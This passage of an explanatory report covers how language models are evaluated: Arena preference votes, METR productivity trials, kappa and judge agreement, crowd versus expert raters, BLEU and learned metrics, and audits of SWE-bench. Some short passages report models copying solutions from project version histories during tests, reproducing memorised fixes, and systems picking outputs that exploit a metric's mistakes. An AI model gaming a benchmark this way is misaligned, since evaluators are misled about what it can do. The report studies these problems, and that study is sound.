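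The factual results also have weaknesses, because models do the checking. Arena argues that models increasingly check facts better than people do. Its adjustment should keep the agents' probabilities right on average, but they could still be biased for particular models. If the agents shared training data with one family of models, for example, they might accept that family's mistakes more readily than other models' mistakes.

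Arena also sells evaluations to companies it ranks, which gives it a commercial interest in them. Roof and Drew, in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*, list OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among its customers. By June 2026, its paid evaluation service had reached annualised revenue of $100 million, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. The factuality results don't simply favour customers, since Google's models fall or stay level. Even so, Arena is not a disinterested judge, and outside researchers should check its claims.

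### What people believe and what they achieve

Someone who votes for an answer has usually not yet acted on it. Even people who have used a model for weeks can misjudge how much it helped them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found this among experienced programmers.

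Sixteen programmers listed real tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on it. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and reported the time they spent on each. Screen recordings showed whether they had followed the rules. When AI was available, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

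The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts were also wrong. Economists predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

In the recordings, programmers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Some also said working with AI took less effort, and work that feels easier may also feel quicker.

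The programmers' forecasts for tasks with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times, so they knew fairly well which tasks would be long. They misjudged only the effect of AI, which is much harder to observe because nobody does the same task both with and without it. Unlike the programmers, an Arena voter can compare two answers to the same prompt, but has usually tried neither in practice.

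The slowdown applies to a narrow setting. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the programmers already knew them well, which left less for AI to contribute. Becker and colleagues say that AI could still save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The programmers also used AI tools from early 2025.

In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 programmers and over 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% among the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial (with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by an estimated 4% among the newcomers (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on task time in either group.

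METR considers the new data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without AI. Those are probably the tasks on which AI helps most, so the true time saving may be larger. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025.

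Programmers' beliefs may contain some information about where AI helps. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated that AI saved 6% of time overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected it to shorten substantially. People's estimates of how much AI helps are harder to trust. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers in which the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

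### When style is part of quality

Defenders of preference votes could argue that style is part of an answer's quality. Arena argues that rewarding style isn't wrong, because a chat model has to communicate well. A clear layout helps a reader find the dose in medical advice, and a frightened person may need a kind answer as well as a correct one. A programmer who finds work less tiring with AI also benefits, even without saving time.

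Preference votes are good evidence of the value of qualities that readers experience directly, such as warmth. They are much weaker evidence when readers use style to judge something they can't see, as when they take confidence for a sign of accuracy. In an experiment by Hosking and colleagues, readers were less likely to notice mistakes in answers that sounded confident. A model doesn't need to sound certain to be liked, though. At equal quality scores, Cohere's Command 52B gave less assertive answers in the study than Meta's Llama 2 13B.

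How much style should count therefore depends on what the answer is for. Someone choosing a model to write birthday poems can reasonably go by the votes alone. Arena's guidance argues that people would prefer a helpful answer that is 90% true to a very short one that is entirely true, unless the stakes are extremely high. They are that high in the paracetamol question, where four of the polished answer's five claims are right but the fifth could damage someone's liver. A weight of 25% on facts may suit an average of all Arena's prompts, but facts should count for more than that in the paracetamol question and for less in a birthday poem.

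## How far judges agree, and whose judgement counts

A ranking based on people's judgements is only useful if other suitable judges would reach similar verdicts. Researchers check this by having several people judge the same answers and counting how often they agree.

### Agreement beyond luck

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. It can look impressive for poor reasons, since two people who voted by tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

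kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judges would agree if each gave each verdict at their usual rate but ignored the answers. Kappa is 1 when judges agree perfectly, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose two judges compare 100 pairs of answers and agree on 80. If each judge picks the first answer half the time, they would agree on about 50 pairs by chance, 25 where both pick the first answer and 25 where both pick the second. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. If each judge picks the first answer 80% of the time, they would agree on about 68 pairs by chance, 64 where both pick the first answer and 4 where both pick the second. Kappa falls to (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, although the judges still agree on 80 pairs.

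Kappa can be low even when judges are careful. Judges may pick the first answer 80% of the time because they favour the answer on the left, or because the first model is better. Kappa is calculated the same way in both cases, so it is best read alongside raw agreement. Researchers also use weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses on a rating scale, and Krippendorff's alpha, which applies the same idea to any number of judges.

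### Arena's votes against expert votes

Chiang and colleagues tested the quality of Arena's votes by having experts judge the same answers. They took 160 random contests between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, and between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experts were Berkeley graduate students who didn't know which model wrote which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each pair. The kappas below are rough estimates from the published win rates, with every verdict counted as a win or a loss.

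| GPT-4 Turbo against | Judges | Raw agreement | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Arena voter and expert 1 | 72.8% | −0.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | Arena voter and expert 2 | 77.8% | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Arena voter and expert 1 | 73.8% | 0.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Arena voter and expert 2 | 83.1% | 0.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 79.4% | 0.2 |

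Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. But GPT-4 Turbo was so much stronger than its opponents that the experts chose it 82% to 90% of the time. Someone who always voted for it without reading anything would have agreed with each expert more often than Arena's voters did. Chiang and colleagues don't explain how they counted ties, and if judges often declared ties, chance agreement would be lower and the kappas higher. A test on two closely matched models would have been more informative. Still, the voters as a group reached the same conclusion as the experts, choosing GPT-4 Turbo in 81% and 76% of contests.

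### Error and taste

Chiang and colleagues report that experts mostly disagreed with each other on prompts with no single right answer, where a case could be made for either reply. Experts disagreed with Arena's voters somewhat more often than with each other, and they attribute most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

Averaging many verdicts helps when judges make mistakes independently, but it can make results worse when most judges make the same mistake. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if each judge has only a 30% chance of spotting the wrong paracetamol limit, a majority of the nine will spot it about 10% of the time.

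Averaging can't remove a difference of taste, because there is no error to cancel. If 60% of readers like short answers and 40% like long ones, a larger sample will measure that split more precisely, but recording "short" as the correct answer will still misrepresent 40% of readers. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) reviews earlier research on this problem and argues that it applies to experts as well as ordinary annotators.

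Expert peer reviewers can agree on a paper's strengths and faults but still rate it differently because they weigh them differently. Reviewers for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, score each paper's contribution, soundness and presentation, then give an overall rating. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) estimated how reviewers as a group turn the three scores into a rating, and measured how far each review departed from that pattern. In a simplified model of the 2026 conference, nearly 16% of decisions would have changed if every reviewer had weighed the criteria as the group did.

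Showing judges the relevant evidence can help separate the two causes. A voter who chose the polished paracetamol answer because they didn't know the NHS limit will probably switch after reading it, but one who prefers full sentences to clipped ones will still prefer them.

### What translation researchers learned

Machine translation researchers faced the problem of judging fluent output years before chatbots became popular. In 2018, Microsoft researchers reported that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. They had asked bilingual crowd workers to rate sentences one at a time.

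Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, showed a sample of the same translations to professional translators. Even the professionals showed no significant preference when they judged how accurately single sentences conveyed the original, choosing the human version in 86 of 189 decisive votes. When they judged whole articles, they chose it in 104 of 178, a significant majority. One article was about an app that the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine gave it three different names, one beginning with "Twitter", and a reader who saw only one sentence at a time could not have noticed the inconsistency. The professionals often disagreed with one another, with kappas between 0.13 and 0.32. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), another study of the Microsoft system, found that professionals agreed with one another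 more than non-experts did and saw a wider gap between human and machine.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) compared how crowd workers and professionals judged translations from a 2020 competition. The competition's crowd workers had placed a human translation from Chinese last of the nine versions they scored. Professionals who marked each error placed it second of ten, behind only another human translation. Because these two groups used different methods, the researchers also had crowd workers and professionals rate the translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. The crowd workers placed the same human translation seventh, while the professionals placed it second.

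The crowd workers mainly failed to tell the translations apart. Their average scores for all ten lay between 4.83 and 5.11, so very small differences decided the order. For English-to-German translations, their scores spanned 0.46 points, while the professionals' spanned 1.84. The professionals' averages were also steadier because they gave three ratings per sentence, while the crowd gave one.

Older studies found crowd workers adequate for this job. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that those studies used weaker translation systems, whose mistakes were probably easier to see. The studies also compared crowd workers with developers of translation software, who usually aren't professional translators. Language models have since become far more fluent, and their remaining errors are likely to be harder for untrained readers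 to find.

### Crowds and experts on language models

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, made a similar comparison for language models. The main dataset, MultiPref, contains 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. Two crowd workers and two experts in the relevant field judged each pair. The two experts disagreed on half the pairs, so Jha concentrated on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these, including 9.2% where they named opposite winners. Some of this disagreement is probably luck, since two people can easily agree by accident. But these pairs are likely to be the easier ones, so the groups may differ more on the rest.

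The crowd's votes and the experts' votes nevertheless ranked the six models in the same order. Many individual differences cancelled out, and most of the models were far enough apart to keep their places. Replacing one group with the other typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points, and two models less than 4.3 points apart had at least a 5% chance of swapping places. Jha, an independent researcher, estimates that changing the judges would alter the order of at least two models in 28% of six-model rankings, 86% of ten-model rankings and nearly all twenty-model rankings. The estimates for larger rankings assume that models are evenly spaced and shift independently, and Jha had only six models to check them against.

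On Arena's scale, 4.3 percentage points correspond to about 30 rating points, nearly the whole spread of the top fifteen models in November 2026. If experts differed from Arena's voters as much as they differed from the crowd in MultiPref, many of those fifteen models would probably change rank.

Agreement between crowd workers and experts varies with the task. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), weighted kappas between the two groups ranged from 0.1 to 0.63, with a median of 0.33. The crowd workers gave higher ratings than the experts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared crowd workers with the human coders for 14 research papers and found an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.199.

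Low agreement with experts is a serious fault when the experts know something the crowd doesn't, such as Chinese or the safe dose of a drug. It is less clearly a fault when the task is to judge empathy. The experts applied formal theories of empathic communication, while the crowd may have given speakers credit for good intentions. A person seeking comfort might react more like the crowd. The label "expert" also covers very different people. The experts in the Arena study were students with a search engine, and one of the two groups Jha compared in a second dataset was the benchmark's own authors.

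### Preferences by age

When the question is one of taste, the voters should resemble the people who will use the model. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, tested how much the choice of voters affects a ranking. Their project, HUMAINE, recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models, from a set of 28, for at least three turns. They then picked a winner or a tie on four specific qualities and overall.

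The researchers fitted an extended Bradley–Terry model, in which each language model has a general score plus adjustments for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics. They then weighted each group by its share of the population in census figures instead of its share of the participants.

Age made the most difference. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Chance accounts for part of any shift, and many models lower in the table had nearly equal scores, so a small change in preference could move them several places. But chance affects all the groups, so it doesn't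 readily explain why age had about twice the effect of politics or ethnicity.

Participants called a tie in 10% of comparisons when choosing an overall winner, but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. The 65% is poor evidence that the models were equally safe, because the conversations may not have tested their safety. People chose their own topics, and 71.5% of conversations were requests for information. A chat about football, for example, gives a model few chances to do anything unethical. Petrova and colleagues recommend testing trust, ethics and safety with conversations designed for the purpose, such as requests for advice when the stakes are high.

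All three authors work for Prolific, a company that supplies research participants, and they recruited their sample through its platform. Prolific stands to gain if developers decide they need carefully balanced panels. The researchers have published their data, so others can check the analysis. Census weighting can correct the share of older people in the sample, but older people who do paid studies online may still be unusually comfortable with computers.

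### Two kinds of volunteer

Arena doesn't select its voters. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. In September 2025, the data-labelling company Scale AI launched a rival ranking, SEAL Showdown, with voters from its own network of contributors. They can use leading models for free in a chat application, which occasionally asks them to compare their current model's answer with another model's. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that voting is voluntary and unpaid.

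Showdown collects votes during ordinary conversations, so its users don't have to visit a site for comparing models. No small group of enthusiasts dominates the voting. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), 95.3% of comparisons came from users who made fewer than 20 each. Scale also knows its voters' age, country and education, so it can publish separate rankings for different groups.

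*Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025) advertises "representative rankings from a global user base", but the technical report describes a much narrower group. In that group, 88.6% of users have a college degree, the median age is 31 and only 7.4% are 55 or older. HUMAINE's results suggest that the shortage of older users matters. If 60% of people under 55 preferred model A to model B, but only 35% of older people did, A would win 58% of the votes with Showdown's mix of ages. In a population where 40% of people are 55 or older, the two models would tie.

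Showdown's results also differ by group. Gu reports that OpenAI's models led among users aged 30 to 50, while Google's Gemini tied with the leaders among those over 50. This fits HUMAINE, where Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older participants. However, Showdown counts one model as better than another only when their confidence intervals don't overlap, so ties are more common in small groups. Gemini also tied with the leaders in Africa and Oceania, the two continents with the fewest users. Some of these ties may reflect a shortage of votes more than a difference in taste.

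### Repeating an evaluation

Other researchers can repeat a human evaluation only if they know exactly how the first team did it. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues note that the field has no standard method, and cite surveys that found flaws and confusion were common in these studies.

When two judges in a group disagree, the researcher needs a rule for deciding the group's verdict, and even this minor choice can change the result. Jha tried several rules on the same MultiPref votes, and the share of pairs on which experts and crowd chose opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%. Most of the rules left the ranking of models unchanged, but one changed the positions of four of the six models. Readers need to know the rule to interpret or reproduce the percentage.

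Popp and colleagues tested whether the form of the question matters. Twenty people judged the same eight texts from four older models, with five people using each of four methods. GPT-4 came first and Mistral 7B last with every method. Llama 2 70B ranked above Luminous Base overall with three methods, but below it when participants compared texts in pairs. With five people per method, that reversal could be due to chance.

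Popp and colleagues estimated that a study large enough to compare the four models would cost €169 in participants' pay with simple ratings and €3,673 with pairwise comparisons. Participants in the pairwise group had to compare every text with every other. Three of the five found this tedious or exhausting, and some began to skim. Läubli and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges agreed more when ranking translations than when scoring them on a five-point scale. Pairwise comparisons can therefore be worth the expense, but probably not when each participant has to judge 28 pairs in one sitting.

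Another problem is that crowd workers at home can paste two answers into a chatbot and submit its verdict as their own. Agreement statistics won't reveal this and may even improve, because workers who consult the same chatbot will tend to give the same verdicts. Popp and colleagues had participants work in an office under supervision, which makes such copying difficult but would be impractical for a study as large as HUMAINE. HUMAINE used a model to check for careless messages and removed people after three warnings, but participants could pass that check and still get their verdicts from a chatbot.

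### Making judgements more reliable

Some of the best-tested improvements to human evaluation come from translation research. Läubli and colleagues included texts with the words shuffled into nonsense to catch inattentive raters, and excluded the verdicts of one professional translator who did badly on them. Judges also need enough context to see the errors that matter, which for a chatbot may mean the whole conversation instead of the last reply.

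Comparisons between models are fairer when the same people judge every model. Freitag and colleagues trained six professionals to mark errors in translations from Chinese, with 5 penalty points for most major errors and 1 for most minor ones. The strictest gave an average of 6.27 points per passage and the most lenient 3.50. If the strictest rater had seen only one system's output, that system would have looked worse than it was. When the same raters judge every system, their strictness affects all the scores equally. If they also judge the same passages from each system, no system is penalised for getting harder passages.

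Freitag and colleagues found that, for a fixed budget, it is better to sample a few sentences from many documents than many sentences from a few. With three consecutive sentences per document, about 950 ratings per system were enough to come close to the full ranking for English to German, and about 3,700 for Chinese to English. Jha recommends that researchers report who the judges were, keep each judge's verdict and vary the order of the answers. Many datasets store only an average or have one judge per item, which makes later checks impossible.

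Strict instructions can also increase agreement, but they sometimes make the results less valid. If a researcher told everyone to choose the longer answer, kappa would be close to 1 and the votes would measure only length. It is better to separate questions of fact from questions of taste. For the two paracetamol answers, a researcher could ask pharmacists whether each figure is correct and ask patients which answer is easier to follow. The pharmacists should agree almost completely, and if they don't, the researcher needs to find out who is wrong. The patients might disagree for good reasons, and the researcher could report their preferences by age or reading ability instead of combining them into one score.

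## Automated metrics and benchmarks

A scoring program costs very little to run and always gives the same answer the same score, so researchers relied on automated scores long before language models could act as judges. The two older kinds are text-overlap metrics, such as BLEU, and benchmarks with answer keys or executable tests.

### How BLEU scores a sentence

BLEU measures how many short word sequences in a translation also occur in the human-written reference. Suppose the reference is "The clinic is not open on Sunday morning", and two systems translate the same sentence:

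- Near-copy: "The clinic is now open on Sunday morning"
- Paraphrase: "The clinic will be closed on Sunday morning"

The paraphrase is correct, while the near-copy means the opposite of the reference. Seven of the near-copy's eight words occur in the reference, compared with five of the paraphrase's eight. The near-copy also shares five of its seven pairs of neighbouring words, and the paraphrase three of seven. A simplified BLEU score multiplies the two fractions and takes the square root:

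Near-copy: √(7/8 × 5/7) = 0.79

Paraphrase: √(5/8 × 3/7) = 0.52

The full formula also includes sequences of three and four words, and takes the fourth root of the product. This widens the gap to 0.50 against 0, because the paraphrase shares no four-word sequence with the reference and a single zero makes the whole product zero. To avoid this, researchers usually add up the matches over a whole test set before calculating the score.

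BLEU has two rules meant to keep poor translations from scoring well. A repeated word counts only as many times as it occurs in the reference, so adding extra copies of "the" doesn't raise the score. BLEU also penalises translations shorter than the reference, because a fragment such as "on Sunday morning" would otherwise get a perfect score if the reference contained that phrase.

Extra references help, but they can't cover every good translation. Koehn (2011) illustrates this with ten different translations of one Chinese sentence, and expects that the translators would produce more versions if they saw the sentence again the next day.

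Later metrics are designed to match meaning as well as wording. The metric chrF compares sequences of characters, so "close" and "closed" count as a partial match. BERTScore uses a language model to represent each word in its context as a list of numbers, then pairs the words whose numbers are most alike. COMET-22 is a learned metric, trained on ratings that people gave to translations between 2017 and 2019. It takes the source sentence, the translation and the reference as input and predicts a human rating. Its score is therefore a proxy for human judgement, like that of a reward model.

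### How well these metrics track human judgement

By the mid-2000s, translation researchers were using BLEU to decide which ideas to pursue. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, argued that researchers relied on it too much, because a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. They gave two examples where BLEU did not correlate with human judgement, and suggested revisiting ideas that researchers had abandoned because they hadn't raised BLEU scores.

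In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, Reiter (2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgement from 34 papers. The evidence supported using BLEU for its original purpose of helping developers of translation systems diagnose their progress, but not for scoring individual texts, testing scientific hypotheses or evaluating anything other than translation. The clinic example shows why single texts are a problem. Over thousands of sentences, unlucky paraphrases affect most systems to a similar degree and largely cancel out, but a system that habitually rephrases will lose points throughout.

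The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) tests metrics every year by comparing their scores with human ratings. For most of the 16 language pairs in 2025, two people rated each translation by marking its errors and then scoring it from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"). Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that large language models ranked translation systems best. For single passages, however, chrF, BERTScore and a similar metric, YiSi-1, did better than both the language models and the learned metrics. Lavie and colleagues found this surprising and could only partly explain it.

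The results from October 2026 were different. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by the Tencent team behind a translation model of that name, reproduces the organisers' figures, which average eight translation directions:

| Metric | How it works | Agreement on single passages | Agreement on ranking systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Model judge | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| COMET-22 | Learned from human ratings | 0.610 | 0.862 |
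| chrF | Character overlap | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU | BLEU on pieces of words | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| xCOMET XXL | Larger learned metric | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of words in context | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | Learned, uses no reference | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The figures for single passages measure how closely differences in a metric's scores follow differences in people's scores. The other column gives Soft Pairwise Accuracy, which measures how well a metric ranks the participating systems (IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, 2026). The two columns use different scales, so figures are comparable only within a column.

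COMET-22 barely beat chrF, a 2015 metric that uses no training data, on single passages and did worse than chrF at ranking systems. The model judge did best on both. Better judges may explain only part of its lead on single passages, because the organisers had changed the rating method, the language pairs and the measure of agreement since 2025.

Learned metrics have other weaknesses. According to Lavie and colleagues, they can give high scores to fluent but irrelevant text, show gender bias and agree poorly with people on languages that have little training data. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics and found that translations of equal quality can receive different scores in different languages. A developer who averages a metric's scores across many languages may therefore get a ranking that people wouldn't agree with.

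WMT still treats human ratings as the standard. Its metrics task takes the correct answers from human annotations (WMT, 2026). In earlier years, the organisers used automated metrics to choose which translation systems people would rate, but Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would rate every system in 2026.

### What answer keys and tests do well

A test with a definite result avoids the problem of paraphrase because it checks what an answer achieves, not how it is worded. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark for software engineering, is an influential example. It uses real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given a report or request, along with the code as it was before the fix, and has to write a change. One set of tests that the model hasn't seen then checks that the change solves the problem, and another checks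 that it hasn't broken anything else. The model passes only if every test succeeds.

A good set of tests will catch damage in a distant part of the program that a person reading the change could easily miss, and a confident explanation of the change doesn't affect the result. Once the tests exist, they take little effort to run. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) drew on 64 runs of the company's o3 model for a later audit. On a benchmark of 500 problems, that makes 32,000 attempts, far more than a panel of engineers could review.

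The same code change will nearly always get the same result, but the score still has a margin of error because the 500 problems are a sample of all those a programmer might meet. For a model that solves 80% of them, the 95% confidence interval is about ±3.5 percentage points, so a one-point lead over another model is weak evidence that it is better.

Benchmarks also take a lot of human work to build. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem version of SWE-bench, after finding that many of the original tasks were unfair. It hired software engineers to review 1,699 of the original tasks. Three engineers reviewed each one, making about 5,100 reviews in total. OpenAI then removed tasks with vague descriptions or unsuitable tests.

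### Faulty items

Many faults survived that review. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because o3 didn't solve them consistently. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the task description, so a model could fix the bug correctly and still fail because it had chosen another name. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three bugs. A further 5.1% had various other faults.

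OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. Later in 2026, it also audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which the company then reviewed in two ways. Software agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their verdicts put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

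Both audits are by OpenAI, which sells coding models and so has an interest in blaming failures on the test. But OpenAI had also helped to create SWE-bench Verified and had recommended SWE-bench Pro, so the findings were embarrassing too. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, offers some outside support. It checks the whole set and puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. OpenAI's figures are higher partly because they include tasks that are too easy, where weak tests let an incomplete fix pass. Without the tasks where this was the main fault, OpenAI's two counts fall to roughly 23% and 25%.

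The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 often failed, so the same rate should not be assumed for the rest of SWE-bench Verified. Choosing those problems also made the audit likely to find tests that were too strict and miss tests that were too lenient, since a model tends to pass the lenient ones.

### Training on the test items

SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, and developers train models on public code, so a model may have seen a problem and its solution before the test, which researchers call contamination. To look for it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the solution and up to 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorised. A model judge rated how much each reply revealed, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the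 answer away.

All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given little more than a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the code that fixed a bug in username checking. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

The experiment shows that contamination exists, but not how much it raised each model's score. One clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that the setting had been added around version 4.1 of the software, which the model could have learned from the release notes. Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous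 six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

Contamination seems less severe in SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI found only rare cases and no model reproduced a complete fix. But a model can also find the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

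### Saturation and narrow coverage

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that it can no longer separate them. This can happen quickly. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Faulty items make it hard to tell where a benchmark's ceiling is. If a model solved every sound problem in SWE-bench Verified and failed the 82 that OpenAI found faulty, it would score 83.6%. In February 2026, the leading score was already close to that, at 80.9%. A higher score might come from better engineering, or from remembering or guessing what the faulty tests required.

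The scores on SWE-bench Pro are even harder to interpret. A score of 80.3% means that a model passed about 587 tasks. By the lower of OpenAI's two counts, only 531 tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Weak tests explain some of these passes, but by the same count they were the main fault in only about 30 tasks. Broken tasks can raise a score as well as lower it, so simply adding them back would not correct it.

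A benchmark can also be sound but narrow. SWE-bench Verified draws all its tasks from 12 projects in one programming language. Its tests check whether code works, but not whether another engineer could understand it or would want to maintain it. The original programmers often settled such questions in long discussions, which a model given only the description can't join. OpenAI now argues for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. It also points to its own GDPval, for which experts write professional tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the work as a whole. This approach costs more, but it makes contamination less likely and lets reviewers credit good solutions that the task's author hadn't thought of.

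### Human judgement and automated scores compared

Automated scores are much easier to repeat than human ones. Tencent had ten professional annotators rate 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. *Hy-MT3* reports that their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. BLEU would give a translation the same score each time, although that score might be wrong.

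The table leaves out model judges, which have some of the strengths and weaknesses of both sides.

| | Human judgement | Automated metrics and benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | High, because somebody has to read every answer, and experts are expensive | Low per run, but writing and checking the items can take thousands of hours of expert work |
| Speed | Often days or weeks, because close comparisons need many judgements | Usually minutes or hours, because computers can mark many answers at once |
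| Repeatability | Limited, because judges differ in strictness, knowledge and taste | High for a given answer, although a model may answer differently on another run |
| Validity | Good for tone, clarity and usefulness, which readers experience directly, but poor for errors they can't see | Good when the key or tests capture the whole task, but poor when a good answer can take many forms |
| Resistance to gaming | Mixed, because new prompts make memorised answers less useful but attractive writing can still win votes | Mixed, because charm has no effect but developers can train on public items or select outputs that a metric favours |
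| Coverage | Wide, because people can judge almost any request they understand | Narrow, because somebody must first write a reference, key or test |

Automated checks work better than human evaluation when the result is definite and the check covers everything that matters. They suit arithmetic, facts with a settled answer, code with a complete specification, and formal mathematics that a proof checker can verify. They are also useful for frequent comparisons during development, when a team wants to know within an hour whether a change has broken something. As Reiter found, BLEU can still help a translation team in this way, as long as the team doesn't treat a small rise in the score as proof of a better system.

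Human judgement is better than automated scoring when quality depends on the reader or when nobody can list the good answers in advance, as with a letter of condolence.

Many tasks have some parts that a program can check and others that need human judgment. Text for a video game contains tags that control its layout, and according to *Hy-MT3*, one broken tag can crash the game. A program can check every tag in a million lines, which would be tedious and unreliable work for a person, but only players can tell whether the jokes are still funny after translation.

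### When the two disagree

Researchers can use gaps between human and automated scores to decide what to investigate. Engineers reviewed the problems in SWE-bench Verified that o3 often failed and found many tests that would reject a correct solution, so a failure there didn't always mean the model's answer was wrong. In translation, a system can generate many versions of a sentence and submit the one that a metric scores highest. If its automated score rises much more than its human ratings, the system is probably exploiting the metric's mistakes.

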